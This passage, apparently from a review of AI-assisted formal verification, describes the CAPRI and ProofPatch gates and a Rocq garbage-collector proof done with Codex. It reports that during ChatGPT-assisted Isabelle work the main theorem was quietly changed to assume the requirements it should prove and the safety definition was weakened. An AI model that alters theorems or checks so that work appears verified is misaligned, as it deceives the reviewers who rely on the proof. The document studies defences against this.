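Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) describe a case where this happened gradually in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*. They were verifying a controller for two connected water tanks in Isabelle, with ChatGPT suggesting proofs. The controller had four requirements: the tanks must not overflow, the water must settle near its target level within a set time, it must stay there while the target is unchanged, and the system must behave acceptably for enough of the time.

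The project began with nine theories and ten unfinished proofs. It grew to sixteen theories, totalling about 6,250 lines, which Isabelle accepted with no unfinished proofs or added axioms. Woodcock and colleagues compared the result with the original outline and found that 16 of the 100 original declarations had changed in substance.

The main theorem had changed most seriously. In outline:

```
intended:  valid parameters and a genuine run of the controller
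           imply safety, settling, tracking and availability

changed:   valid parameters, settling, tracking and availability
           imply safety, settling, tracking and availability
```

The changed theorem is true, but it assumes three of the four requirements it was supposed to prove. Its name stayed the same, so a reader could easily think the project had proved all four. Another change replaced < with ≤ in the definition of safety, so a tank filled exactly to capacity now counted as safe. This left no margin for measurement errors.

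Woodcock and colleagues didn't count every change as an error, because some of the other changes were necessary, for example to define several concepts that the outline had not. They classified the changes without an independent judge, so the exact figure of 16 depends partly on their interpretation.

To rebuild the proof, they used CAPRI, a tool that accepts a revision only if it passes two separate tests:

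Accept = Build and Conforms

In CAPRI, Isabelle builds the revision, and a separate checker then compares it with a protected baseline and a list of permitted edits. For an ordinary repair, the list might allow changes to one proof but not to statements, definitions, assumptions or imports. In a control test where the target theorem had become trivial, Isabelle accepted the revision and CAPRI rejected it. CAPRI also runs the comparison before the build, so it can reject obviously forbidden edits without running Isabelle.

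The rebuilt version completed all ten proofs within the original nine theories. Its main theorem no longer assumes the four requirements outright, but it assumes that the controller's run meets a detailed description, which itself includes conditions on safety and tracking. Nobody has yet proved that real runs of the modelled controller meet this description, and Woodcock and colleagues list that proof as a separate unfinished task.

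### Keeping human reviews up to date

CAPRI blocks unauthorised edits, but people still have to judge whether an authorised change is right. ProofPatch records each judgement and works out when somebody needs to make it again.

When a reviewer accepts or rejects a Lean theorem, ProofPatch stores the decision with the theorem's recursive key and a hash of its informal description. The key leaves out the proof because the kernel checks the proof. ProofPatch later keeps the decision only if the description is unchanged and the statement and the definitions it depends on are identical to the reviewed ones or equal to them by Lean's rules of computation.

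Reviewers can also lock a statement or definition. In Che and colleagues' running example, a function moves a number into a given interval, and a patch swaps the order of two of the function's operations. The result is the same for ordinary intervals, but if the lower limit is 5 and the upper limit is 0, the old function turns 7 into 5 and the new one turns it into 0. Every proof still passes, but ProofPatch blocks the patch because a reviewer had locked the definition. It sends six of the seven reviews back to the reviewer, who finds that all six earlier decisions still stand.

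In the test on Mathlib revisions, ProofPatch returned exactly the 118 reviews that depended on something that had changed, or about one for every two revisions. This exact match was guaranteed because the test used the tool's own definition of a relevant change. The most careful method based on source text missed only one of the 118 but returned 1,831 reviews in total.

Some of the reviews that ProofPatch returned would still have been right. When one commit changed a technical detail of a definition, the tool returned the reviews of 26 theorems that still stated the same facts. The old and new definitions could be proved equal in Lean, but not by computation alone, so the tool left the decision to the reviewer.

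ProofPatch can also look for faults in a statement, for instance by searching for counterexamples or testing whether a theorem's assumptions contradict each other. On 1,527 statements that people had already labelled, these two checks flagged 47 as faulty, and 45 of those were labelled faulty. But even with a broader set of warnings, the tool found only about 8 per cent of the faulty statements. Most of those it missed were true and consistent but had the wrong meaning, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a statement is correct.

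Che and colleagues also tested the gate on an AI agent. In 344 runs, ProofPatch never accepted a file with a changed locked statement or an unfinished proof. The agent submitted such a file in only 13 of those runs, which makes this weaker evidence than it sounds. In most of the other runs, the agent submitted a valid repair, returned the file unchanged or produced code that didn't compile.

### When the requirement changes

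A requirement can also change while the formal statement stays the same. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) reports such a case in a Rocq proof about a garbage collector, a program that frees memory other programs no longer need. The collector sorts objects by age and usually examines only the young ones. The original proof assumed that no old object points to a younger one, which was true as long as programs could not modify existing objects.

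Wang's project extended the collector to programs that can modify objects, which made the assumption false. The collector now keeps a record of every pointer from an old object to a younger one, so it doesn't free a young object that is still in use. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, proposed adding a condition to the proof that this record is complete. Wang accepted the condition after checking that it matched what the collector was supposed to do.

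Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit compared the theorem's assumptions with the C code's specification and found that the specification still contained the old condition. The proof about the C code was therefore valid only for memory without the pointers the extension was meant to support. The old condition came from the earlier human-written proof. Removing it was part of three days of auditing and cleanup, which took 9.3 of Codex's 59.3 active hours.

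Neither ProofPatch nor CAPRI would have flagged this condition, because both detect changes to the formal text, which had stayed the same. Wang found it by tracing each assumption of the final theorem back to the specification. During the project, Codex could add lemmas freely, but it had to discuss new or changed definitions, and it could add a precondition only with evidence that the C program needed it. A gate could enforce similar rules by requiring human approval for changes to definitions and preconditions. But when a program's purpose changes, someone also has to reread the unedited assumptions.
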